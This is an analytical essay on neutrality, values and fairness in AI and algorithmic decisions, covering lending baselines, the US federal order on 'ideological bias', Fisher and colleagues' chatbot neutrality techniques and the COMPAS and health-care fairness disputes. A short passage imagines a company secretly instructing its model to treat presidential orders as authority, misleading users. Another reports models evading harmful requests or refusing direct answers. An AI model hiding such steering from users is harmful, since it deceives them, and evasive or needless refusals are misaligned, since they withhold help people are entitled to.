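The choice is harder if the officers were scrupulously fair, but generations of low pay and exclusion from home ownership left southern families with less in savings, so that only 600 of the 1,000 would repay. A program that predicts repayment correctly will now favour northerners. If the bank leaves the program alone, it takes people's present ability to repay as its baseline, whereas adjusting the program moves the baseline closer to a world without the earlier exclusion. More accurate predictions won't settle the choice,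 because both sides can accept the predictions and still disagree about who should bear the burden of that history.

Removing race and sex from the data doesn't avoid the choice, because a program can still favour one group, as the warehouse program did. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform for *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, and warn that the same can happen in lending. *Big Data and Discrimination* describes a simulation based on real mortgage data, in which limiting the information an algorithm could use sometimes widened the price gaps between groups.

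American lending records also come from a market that the law has long shaped. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, found that lenders subject to fair lending laws have for decades run programmes to test for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. A bank that trains a model on recent decisions therefore has no record of a market without government. Its data reflect the effects of those programmes and of any discrimination they missed.

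Bernstein rejects Sunstein's claims that the justices thought judge-made law was part of nature, that they were trying to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court changed course because it recognised a mistake about baselines. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) conceded that the article "was not a work of legal history", but maintained that the Court had used judge-made law as a baseline for questioning legislation. Their disagreement about 1905 does not affect the choice the bank has to make.

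Bennett raised a more serious objection in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, a 1994 review of Sunstein's book *The Partial Constitution*. Bennett complained that Sunstein used "status quo" to mean existing property in one place and little more than a widely held opinion in another. Sunstein also defended private property because people plan around what they own and it gives them some independence from the state. If those are good reasons to respect existing property, a bank can offer similar ones for keeping its program, such as that borrowers benefit from a standard that stays the same from year to year. Sunstein wanted the baseline to be chosen by reasoning, but Bennett found no guidance in the book about which reasons count.

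Raz was more pessimistic, and held that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one. Raz's example was Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side during the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. If Uruguay could have sold both sides something that only one of them lacked, refusing would arguably have hindered that side, but most people would say that starting to sell during the war would have broken neutrality. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that there was a neutral course, because each side had gone to war with reasonable expectations about who would supply it. Iwasa answers that such expectations vary with people's assumptions.

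Raz's view seems too strong for the bank with biased officers, since a lender has an obvious reason to care about repayment. His view is more plausible for the bank whose customers inherited different amounts of wealth. In both cases, Sunstein's argument shows that "we left it alone" is not a sufficient defence, but it doesn't show that the bank should change anything.

### Whether neutrality can be defended without values

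A government that wants chatbots to be neutral about religion could argue that people should make up their own minds, or that the state owes believers and unbelievers equal respect. These are the usual defences of neutrality, and both are moral claims that a theocrat would reject. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, concluded that neutral politics has no neutral justification, because it competes with theocratic, Stalinist and other kinds of politics.

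Dworkin reached a similar conclusion while defending liberalism in The New York Review of Books in January 1983. Dworkin considered how liberals who treat neutrality as their most basic principle could answer a preacher who asks why the law shouldn't enforce true morality. They can't appeal to equality, because they are supposed to derive equality from neutrality. Dworkin thought it would be exactly wrong to give the answer they are tempted to give, that all views about how to live are merely subjective, because people should be free to choose how to live only if the choice matters a great deal. They can't use autonomy to justify neutrality either, because Dworkin wrote that, in the relevant sense, the two are the same thing. Dworkin instead based neutrality on equality, because a state that enforces one view of the good life fails to treat its citizens with equal respect.

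The philosopher Charles Larmore is a leading defender of political liberalism, the view that citizens should leave many of their deepest convictions out of the principles they share. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, he criticised John Stuart Mill for defending liberty by appealing to individuality, a value Larmore called "far from uncontroversial". But in *Respect for Persons* (2005), Larmore accepts that political liberalism "must itself have a moral grounding", which he finds in respect for persons.

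Larmore does not see this as a problem, and it need not be one, since a principle can rest on a value without favouring either side of the dispute it governs. Republicans and Democrats can both believe that the state owes citizens equal respect while disagreeing about taxes and abortion. A rule based on that belief is neutral between them, but not between them and a theocrat who rejects it. Larmore adds that the idea of equal human dignity can be valid for everyone even though it grew out of particular religious and cultural traditions.

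Dworkin also limited what neutrality covers, which matters for the American dispute. A neutral state can't justify a law by claiming that a religious life is better than a secular one, but it can act on a controversial theory of justice, because liberalism is itself such a theory. Dworkin made this point against Bruce Ackerman, a law professor who had tried to derive economic equality from neutrality alone. In one of Ackerman's stories, two settlers, Manic and Depressive, start with equal shares on a new planet. Manic works hard, makes a fortune and wants to leave it to Manic junior. Depressive junior asks why he shouldn't have the equal start that Manic had, and Ackerman leaves Manic with no answer.

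Dworkin suggested that Manic could say people have a right to give away what they have fairly earned, which doesn't imply that anyone is superior. Depressive junior may have a good reply, but it will have to be an argument about justice. The bank's southern applicants are in much the same position. Dworkin's kind of neutrality neither requires the bank to make up for inherited disadvantage nor forbids it to do so. Colorado's legislators therefore didn't violate that neutrality merely by acting on a theory of justice that many people reject. For the same reason, an official can't use it to exclude DEI from AI models merely because DEI includes a contested theory of justice.

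### Whether the federal order takes a side

The order names DEI as its example of an ideological dogma. Critics say this takes a side in the dispute the order is supposed to keep out of AI. According to the Brennan Center, the administration expects companies to adopt an ideology that includes the views that efforts against workplace discrimination are an attack on merit, that the state should not recognise transgender people, and that climate change is not real. A company that wanted to please the administration could instruct its model to treat Trump's executive orders as an authority on these subjects. Users would get answers that sounded objective, and they would have no way to see the instruction.

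Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, focuses on the order's vagueness. It calls the policy "coerced ideological compliance" and notes that developers have to guess what "ideological bias" means. Its best example is from Missouri, where Andrew Bailey, then attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to rate the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey's office suggested that the chatbots had disregarded "objective historical facts". But any such ranking is an opinion, however well informed, including one that put Trump first. Bailey was not enforcing the federal order, so the episode shows only how an official might use a demand for objectivity.

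Vague wording matters more when the official who interprets it also controls a large contract. The Brennan Center notes that Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts after falling out with Elon Musk, then backed down. It also notes that Amazon sued the first Trump administration in 2019, alleging that officials had steered a $10 billion military contract to Microsoft out of hostility to Jeff Bezos. A court dismissed the suit after the Pentagon drew up a new contract and gave Amazon part of it. A company that remembers these disputes might adjust its model without being asked.

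The order's defenders have two reasonable answers. First, a rule against "dogmas such as DEI" also covers other dogmas, just as a rule against weapons such as knives covers guns, so a developer who deliberately built a white nationalist model would break it too. Second, the critics were making predictions, since both commentaries appeared within ten days of the signing. The Brennan Center said it was too early to know how companies would respond. It noted that the order directs agencies to give vendors latitude, and that companies might do little more than change how they describe their models.

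These answers weaken the prediction that chatbots will soon repeat the administration's opinions, but they do less to support the claim that the order is neutral. If a later president issued the same order with the words "such as Christian nationalism", conservatives would notice at once which views officials were meant to scrutinize, and they would be right to object.

### Influence, aims and labels

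Any useful chatbot will influence someone, but that doesn't make all chatbots equally partisan. A history teacher who assigns readings for and against the bombing of Hiroshima influences the class by choosing the readings. A teacher who fails every pupil who disagrees with him is much more partisan, and we can see the difference without finding a perfectly neutral teacher. Raz himself wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

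Many arguments against neutrality are arguments against neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that Rawls thought it "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably tilt the social climate. Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification don't depend on effects, so a critic who finds that a neutral rule helped one party has not shown that the people who wrote it intended that or gave partisan reasons for it.

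Neutrality of aim is hard to verify because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, outsiders can never be certain what a decision-maker intended. It is also a low standard. The bank may not have meant to favour northerners when it first used its program, but if a manager sees the approval rates of 70% and 40% and does nothing, the bank's innocence becomes harder to believe. The same applies to a developer who learns that a model favours one party and leaves it that way. The federal principle, which is mainly about intentional encoding, would probably excuse that developer. That may not satisfy people who want an end to "woke" answers, just as the bank's good intentions would not satisfy the southern applicants.

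If every rule rests on values, as even a speed limit does, then calling Colorado's act or Trump's order "value-laden" is not an objection to it. The Justice Department and the Brennan Center both have to argue that the values are bad, that the rule serves them badly, or that the government had no right to impose them. Iwasa welcomes this result and wants people to debate which good to seek rather than how to be neutral.

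These replies refute the midpoint argument as a general case against neutrality. The arguments about untouched models and baselines still hold, because their conclusion is only that a developer, a bank or a government can't justify leaving a system alone by calling that the natural state. The point that neutrality needs a moral defence also holds, though it is a problem only for people who thought neutrality was free of values.

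The charge is strongest against the federal order, whose opening section justifies it by condemning one side's ideas by name. Critics can cite that section without having to show that the order helps one party or that perfect neutrality is possible. A government could avoid the charge by naming no doctrine and giving a reason that supporters and opponents of DEI could both accept, such as a user's interest in knowing when a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

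## The view that a requirement can rest on values and still be fair

Even a reason that both supporters and opponents of DEI could accept would be a value judgment. Many defenders of fairness and misinformation rules build on this point, arguing that value judgments need not be arbitrary or partisan. Philosophers of science have worked out how researchers can hold values and still produce findings that others can trust. Political philosophers have asked how a state can impose a moral rule on citizens who disagree about morality.

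An audit is a good test case for their answers. Suppose a state makes the warehouse company hire an independent auditor to check whether its interviewing program discriminates against women. The auditor has values like everyone else, and both the company's managers and its critics need to be able to trust the report.

### Values and the standard of proof

In the second half of the 20th century, many philosophers held that scientists should keep moral and political values out of their judgments about what the evidence shows. Heather Douglas's *Values in Science* traces this "value-free ideal" to a debate in the 1950s. Richard Rudner had argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists can't avoid weighing the risk of being wrong (inductive risk). Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists could state probabilities instead. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that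 a scientist must also decide when a probability is well enough supported to state.

The auditor faces Rudner's problem. Suppose the records cover 40 men and 40 women, and the program passed 24 of the men and 16 of the women. If the program gave everyone an even chance, a gap of eight or more in either direction would turn up about 9 times in 100. An auditor who wrongly reports discrimination may cause the company to scrap a harmless program, while one who wrongly reports none lets women keep losing interviews. Jeffrey would tell the auditor to report the 9% figure and let the regulator weigh those errors.

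That is good advice, but the auditor has already made smaller judgments to get the number. For example, some applicants withdrew before the program scored them, and the auditor had to count them as rejected or leave them out. Douglas describes a real case of this kind, in which researchers gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Toxicologists disagreed about what some of the slides showed, and repeating the study would have cost millions of dollars.

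Douglas says that values play an indirect role when they help someone decide whether the evidence is strong enough. In a direct role, a value is a reason for the conclusion. An auditor who finds discrimination because he thinks warehouse companies deserve a warning, or finds none because he hopes to be hired again, has replaced evidence with a value. Douglas accepts direct roles at other stages, such as choosing what to study. Legislators can choose to require an audit by sex because they care about women's opportunities, and the auditor can still report honestly on the records.

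Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objects that this distinction is ambiguous. Douglas answers that it concerns the logical role a value plays in someone's reasoning. But people can't observe an auditor's reasoning, and auditors can deceive themselves, so Douglas proposes watching how auditors respond to new evidence. If records for another 400 applicants show almost equal pass rates, the auditor should withdraw the finding. An auditor who refuses either has an extreme view of which error matters or wanted the finding all along, and Douglas would not rely on that auditor in both cases. The same test works for officials who enforce a misinformation rule. If they keep labelling a claim false after researchers have confirmed it, they are basing the decision on something other than evidence.

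### Criticism from people with other values

Douglas's test can expose a stubborn auditor, but it is less useful for detecting a mistake that all auditors share. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Helen Longino starts from the fact that data support a conclusion only in combination with background assumptions. A correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones regulate behaviour and don't merely accompany it. Social values often enter through such assumptions, which people rarely state.

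Our auditor might assume that a good warehouse worker is one who stays for a year, because everybody in recruitment does. A shift supervisor might reply that accuracy matters more, and that people returning to work after raising children make fewer packing mistakes.

Longino therefore wants communities of researchers to meet four conditions. They must have places to publish criticism, respond to that criticism, share public standards, and give people roughly equal intellectual authority. An audit could meet these conditions if the auditor published the method, invited comments from employers and women's groups, answered them, and considered the supervisor's objection on its merits. An audit that only the company's lawyers read would meet almost none of them.

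This approach brings more values into research instead of removing them. Longino discusses genetic explanations of racial differences in IQ scores. She thinks a commitment to equality is no reason to reject such an explanation outright, but is a good reason to develop a rival one, such as the psychologist Claude Steele's theory that anxiety about performance lowers some people's scores. Likewise, critics of disparate impact rules who think applicants' own choices explain the gap at the warehouse can develop that explanation and test it. An auditing profession would be weaker if all its members had progressive politics, or if they all agreed with the Trump administration.

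Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity of this kind amounts to agreement on standards that depend on context, and that Longino's reason for wanting diversity is political. The objection has some force, since a well-run debate can still end in a false conclusion. Longino accepts that open criticism guarantees nothing and that later critics may overturn what earlier ones approved. For a legal requirement, though, a political reason for hearing many sides is a good one, because the people a law binds have a claim to be heard.

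### Claims that mix fact and value

"The program passed 16 of 40 women" is a plain statement of fact. "Screening by career gaps makes hiring less fair to women" is a mixed claim, Anna Alexandrova's term in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* for an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term depends on a value judgment. One of her examples is the finding that long commutes go with lower well-being.

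The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to avoid such judgments. He would have the auditor write that if fairness means equal pass rates, the program is unfair. Anyone can check that claim without taking a view on fairness. Alexandrova answers that someone still has to choose which definitions to examine, and that researchers make similar choices throughout their work. Knowing the facts also improves people's values. Psychologists, for example, came to regard attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what institutions did to orphans.

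Alexandrova warns that researchers may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may fail to notice that they are using values at all. For example, a British Treasury economist once told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

Alexandrova proposes three rules against these dangers, and an auditor could follow all of them:

1. **State the value judgments.** The report would say at the start what it means by "fair", and acknowledge that others define it differently.
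2. **Check whether the result survives the disagreement.** The auditor could try two definitions, equal pass rates and identical treatment of applicants with identical work histories. A program that takes five points off every woman's score would normally fail on both, so people can agree that it discriminates without agreeing about fairness. The program that marks down career gaps fails on the first definition and passes on the second.
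3. **Where the result does not survive, consult the people concerned.** Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's statistics office asked the public what its measure of national well-being should include. Alexandrova would go further and bring experts, policymakers and a sample of the people affected together to deliberate.

Alexandrova admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. A legislature that holds hearings and then defines discrimination in a statute is doing a rough version of the same thing. The people who lose the vote may still feel that the majority has imposed its values on them.

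### Reasons that other citizens could accept

John Rawls tried to explain when people who lose a political disagreement should still accept the result. He was developing the idea of public reason, which requires that common rules be justifiable in some sense to everyone they are meant to bind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. The test of reciprocity in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) requires people who propose a law on a basic question of justice to think it at least reasonable for others to accept their terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are dominated or manipulated.

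It is not enough for the others to understand the reason. Rawls observes that the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him. But Rawls doesn't require everyone to agree. When officials and citizens have argued in this way and voted, the law binds even those who think another law would have been better.

The ban on disparate treatment easily passes this test. Its supporters can say that everyone should have a fair chance of a job, and Rawls counts fair opportunity among the ideas that any acceptable view of justice must include. A Baptist and an atheist can both accept that reason, since either could be in the minority where they live. An employer who thinks scripture confines women to the home will reject that reason, but can't offer women an opposing one that they could accept as equals.

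Disparate impact is a harder case, and I think the employer's defence of business necessity makes the rule fair. With that defence, the rule rests on the idea that employers shouldn't exclude people by a criterion the job doesn't need. It would otherwise rest on the much more contested idea that each group should get an equal share of the jobs.

Colorado's exemption for systems meant to "redress historical discrimination" shows a limit of the test. Supporters can appeal to fair opportunity for people held back by past discrimination, while opponents can appeal to the same principle to argue that every applicant deserves to be judged as an individual. Rawls would allow both arguments, so he could accept a law with or without the exemption. He acknowledges that people who share political values may rank them differently. Citizens who agree on a principle can therefore still disagree seriously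 about how to apply it, and they have to settle that disagreement by voting.

Rawls also limits who has to give public reasons. The duty falls on judges, officials and candidates, and on citizens when they judge those people. It doesn't apply to the media or to ordinary discussion, and it is a moral duty rather than a legal one, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. His argument therefore supports asking legislators to give public reasons when they regulate AI, but it doesn't support a law requiring chatbots to give only such reasons. A chatbot can still explain Calvin's theology, or argue for it on request.

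### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues try to put a modest kind of neutrality into a form developers can implement. They argue that complete neutrality is impossible, for the conceptual and technical reasons other critics give, but that developers should approximate it. They defend neutrality on the usual grounds of free choice and equal respect, and add that it is hard to know which view is best. They also list reasons not to pursue neutrality too far: users often prefer models that agree with them, companies have free speech rights, and too many viewpoints can overwhelm a reader.

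They take the idea of approximation from Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Iwasa reads Raz as saying almost the opposite, that a state can't achieve or even approach neutrality between ideas of the good life. Both views can be right about different cases. If a chatbot writes 600 rousing words for one party's candidate and 80 dull ones for the other's, nearly everyone would agree that two speeches of similar length and energy would be more neutral. But people would disagree about whether a party with 1% of the vote should get an equally good speech, because they start from different baselines.

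Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques, of which four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system, and one to the market. They judge each technique by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair to all viewpoints, and whether it leaves users in control of the information they get.

| Technique | What happens | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
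| Refusal | The model declines to answer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information but no direct answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats all users and similar topics alike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
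| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No technique does well on everything, because every technique the researchers rate as safe takes control away from the user. These yes-or-no ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and they are blunt. Refusal gets a "yes" for fairness, for instance, though the researchers point out that a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased.

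Uniform neutrality means someone who asks where to register to vote gets an equally helpful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. It doesn't make each answer neutral, since a model could lavishly praise both Trump and Obama. Reflective neutrality is modeled on therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it, but a system that does this for politics may only reinforce what users already believe.

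Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for system transparency, which would show a model's leanings on several scales and possible sources of bias, such as its training data. They foresee that a government could abuse the label by requiring developers to report how much a model supports the current leader. Neutrality through diversity relies on competition between models with different leanings. Fisher and colleagues think this competition doesn't exist yet because most models researchers have examined lean liberal.

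They also tested how ten models answered several kinds of question, having decided in advance which technique suited each kind. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the answers. On 150 contested political topics, GPT-4o itself presented several views 99% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also refused all 30 harmful requests, while R1 refused only 17% outright and mostly evaded the rest. The researchers considered refusal appropriate for questions that assumed a conspiracy theory was true, such as how much longer "they" could keep it secret, but none of the ten models refused them.

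The researchers expected a direct answer to questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only 8% of the time and usually presented several views. Presenting several views on whether slavery is wrong would be absurd, but the declaration also includes rights to medical care and paid holidays, which Americans do argue about, so a cautious answer may sometimes have been better.

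The labels were also less reliable on human rights, where human raters agreed with GPT-4o's labels only half the time, compared with 75% overall. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence that the framework can detect differences between models than of how today's chatbots behave.

### One question and four answers

If a user asks whether companies should set diversity targets for hiring, a model that refuses to answer takes no side, but the user learns nothing. The refusal is even-handed only if the model would also refuse to say whether companies should abolish such targets.

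A model that avoids the question might explain what a target is and add that many large companies have set one. Some readers will take that as a recommendation. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model how much of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies that the current share is 30%, the answer can sound like approval of that figure.

A model that presents reasonable views could produce an answer that covers three positions. Supporters think targets counteract habits that keep qualified people out. Opponents think targets push employers to judge people by race or sex. Others would advertise jobs more widely but leave selection alone. This answer is longer, but it would probably serve most users best.

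A model that labels its bias would say that it favours targets, give its reasons and warn that this is a progressive position. That is honest, but the warning may do little to reduce the bias's influence. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

### Reasonable views and one-sided evidence

Some people believe that women shouldn't have paid jobs at all, and a developer has to decide whether that view belongs on the list. Rawls left the word "reasonable" vague on purpose, according to Fisher and colleagues, but he did say that reasonable people at least accept constitutional democracy and treat one another as free and equal. A developer could leave out the view about women on that ground. This minimum doesn't help with factual claims, because someone who thinks the Earth is flat can still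 be reasonable in this sense. For those claims, a developer also needs a standard of evidence.

Somebody will have to apply both standards. A developer could sort requests with a fixed set of questions, which outsiders can inspect but which works badly for unusual cases. Or it could let users vote for the answers they prefer, which is more flexible but may crowd out minorities. Courts face a similar problem when they decide what a "reasonable" person would have done, and they deal with it by giving reasons and allowing appeals. A developer that published its list of views and answered objections would be doing something similar, and would come closer to meeting Longino's conditions.

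Balance can also mislead when the evidence is mostly on one side. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so a model that gives both equal space may have to include worse information. Their sorting procedure treats climate change as a topic with contested facts and directs sincere questions about such topics towards a balanced overview, although they concede that whether humans cause climate change is a hard case. A model that followed the procedure literally could present a well-established finding as one opinion among several.

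Developers can avoid much of this by having the model separate the factual part of a question from the rest. For example, the model should give the factual answer on whether humans are warming the planet, but it can present several views on what governments should do about it. Some questions are harder to divide. "Do diversity targets work?" is a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense, because "work" could mean that a company hires more women, makes more money or faces fewer complaints. The model could report the evidence for each meaning and where the results differ, so that users can see which part of the answer depends on what they care about.

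## Does a fairness requirement make a system less accurate?

The Justice Department claims that laws like Colorado's make models produce false results. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) told the FTC the opposite in July, saying that testing and debiasing make AI systems "more accurate, not less". Each claim is true of some systems. If a bias is a mistake, as when a camera fails to recognise some people's faces, correcting it makes the system more accurate. But if a rule requires equal results from a system whose predictions are right, the system will make more mistakes. It is often hard to tell which case applies, because the records needed to check may be biased too.

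### What a rule can equalise

Suppose the courts in two towns, Easton and Weston, use the same program to predict which defendants the police will arrest again within two years. Each town has 1,000 defendants, and the program flags some of them as high risk. Within two years, the police arrest 500 of the defendants in Easton again and 200 of those in Weston. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome the program is meant to predict, is 50% in Easton and 20% in Weston.

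| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and arrested again | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but not arrested again | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, but arrested again | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and not arrested again | 400 | 760 |

The same arithmetic would apply to men and women, or to Black and white defendants. A fairness rule could ask for any of these kinds of equality:

- **Equal selection rates.** The program flags the same share of each group. Here it flags 50% of defendants in Easton and 20% in Weston, so it fails. The four-fifths rule for hiring tests is a loose version of this standard.
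- **Equal error rates.** The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the program wrongly flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it missed. Both rates have to match. The program misses 20% in each town, but it wrongly flags 100 of 500 people in Easton (20%) and only 40 of 800 in Weston (5%), so it fails again.
- **Equal predictive value.** The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people whom the police do arrest again. It is 80% in both towns, so the program passes.

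A judge who wants to know how far to trust a flag will find this program fair. Someone in Easton who won't reoffend may disagree, because they are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in Weston.

Better programming can't remove this conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by an identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

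FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. The identity follows from counting people. The program correctly flags a share of the group equal to p × (1 − FNR). For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p then gives them as a share of the people with no new arrest, which is the FPR.

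With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the calculation for Easton is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For Weston, where only the base rate differs, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%.

If two groups have different base rates, a program with equal predictive values for both can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The exception is a program that never flags anyone wrongly. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for programs that give people a score instead of a flag.

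People still have to choose which equality to give up. The court could keep the predictive value at 80% and lower Easton's false positive rate to 5%, but the program could then flag only 125 people there and would miss 80% of those whom the police arrest again. It could instead give both towns Easton's error rates. The crudest way is to flag another 120 people in Weston who would not have been arrested again, which helps nobody in Easton and means that only half the flags in Weston are correct. Chouldechova thinks it may be best, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, because even a small difference makes it possible to bring the error rates much closer together.

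The identity shows which kinds of equality can exist together, not how accurate a program is. Accuracy in the ordinary sense is the share of predictions that turn out right, which is 80% in Easton and 92% in Weston. A program can satisfy any of these kinds of equality whether its accuracy is high or low.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these measures began in May 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The company Northpointe sold it to courts. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched defendants scored before trial with their later criminal records and counted any score of 5 or more as a flag.

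| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high score. Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to the defendants, especially those the program had wrongly marked as future criminals.

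Both sides had their figures right. Northpointe defended equal predictive value and ProPublica asked for equal error rates, but with base rates of 51% and 39%, no imperfect program could have provided both. Some critics blamed ProPublica's low cut-off, but Chouldechova found a large gap in error rates at a cut-off of 7 too. The gap narrowed but remained when she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones before the adjustment and 1.7 times as high after it.

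ProPublica made one mistake in building its dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that this mistake inflated the reoffending rate across all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. However, the predictive values in the table are probably too high for both groups.

### Corrections that remove mistakes

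There is a right answer to whether a photograph shows a particular person. Police forces increasingly use facial recognition, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that these systems are less accurate for women and Black people. Suppose a system misidentifies 1 in 100 white men and 10 in 100 Black women. If the developer adds better photographs of Black women to the training data and reduces their error rate to 1 in 100, the system becomes fairer and more accurate, and no white man is worse off. The developer could also equalise the error rates by making the system misidentify more white men, which would be absurd. A rule that only requires equal error rates allows both approaches.

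A program can also be biased because it ignores information about one group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups 20% of defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The official's program uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but it gives every white defendant the average, 20%. Each score is correct on average, and the cut-off is the same for everyone. Yet the court detains the Black defendants who score 40% and no white defendants. Using prior arrests for white defendants as well would end the discrimination and improve the predictions.

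The most important real example comes from health care. American health systems use prediction programs to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, they apply these programs to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and it did not use race.

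The algorithm predicted costs well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for this such as transport, demands from work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Because their costs were lower, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for help, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Closing this gap in health would have raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

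The researchers then trained new versions of the program, changing only what it predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each version scored highest.

| What the program predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

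Somebody has to decide what the program should predict before anyone can measure its accuracy. The version that predicted illness was better at identifying sick people and worse at identifying people whose care would be expensive. Anyone who thinks the purpose is to help the sick will say that the correction made the program more accurate. But the manufacturer had a reason for its original choice, since one aim of these care programmes is to save money, and a hospital that cared only about its budget would say the same change made the program less accurate.

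The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Working with the researchers, it tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted costs. By their measure, this removed 84% of the bias.

### Equal results and accurate predictions

Critics of fairness rules have a stronger case when the predictions are already correct, because equal selection rates require mistakes whenever base rates differ. A perfect program for Easton and Weston would flag the 500 people in Easton whom the police will arrest again, the 200 in Weston, and nobody else. A rule that requires equal selection rates might make it flag 350 in each town. It would then miss 150 people in Easton and wrongly flag 150 in Weston, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 85%.

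Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on real defendants to estimate how fairness rules would affect violent crime. Suppose a court can detain 30% of defendants before trial and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible. It should detain the people with the highest risk, which means using one cut-off for everybody. If a rule requires equal detention rates between two groups, the court has to release some people above that cut-off in one group and detain the same number below it in the other. If the risk estimates are right, violent crime will rise.

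Among 3,377 defendants in Broward County, a single cut-off for all races detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equalising those rates raised the estimated amount of violent crime by released defendants by 9%. Equalising false positive rates raised it by 7%, and equalising detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions raised it by 4%. Each change required different cut-offs for different races. This is disparate treatment, which supports the Justice Department's objection to liability for unintentional impact.

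The single cut-off also harms people, because it detained 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the white ones. Preventing violent crime and keeping harmless people out of jail are both good aims, and the 9% figure doesn't show how much of one a court should give up for the other.

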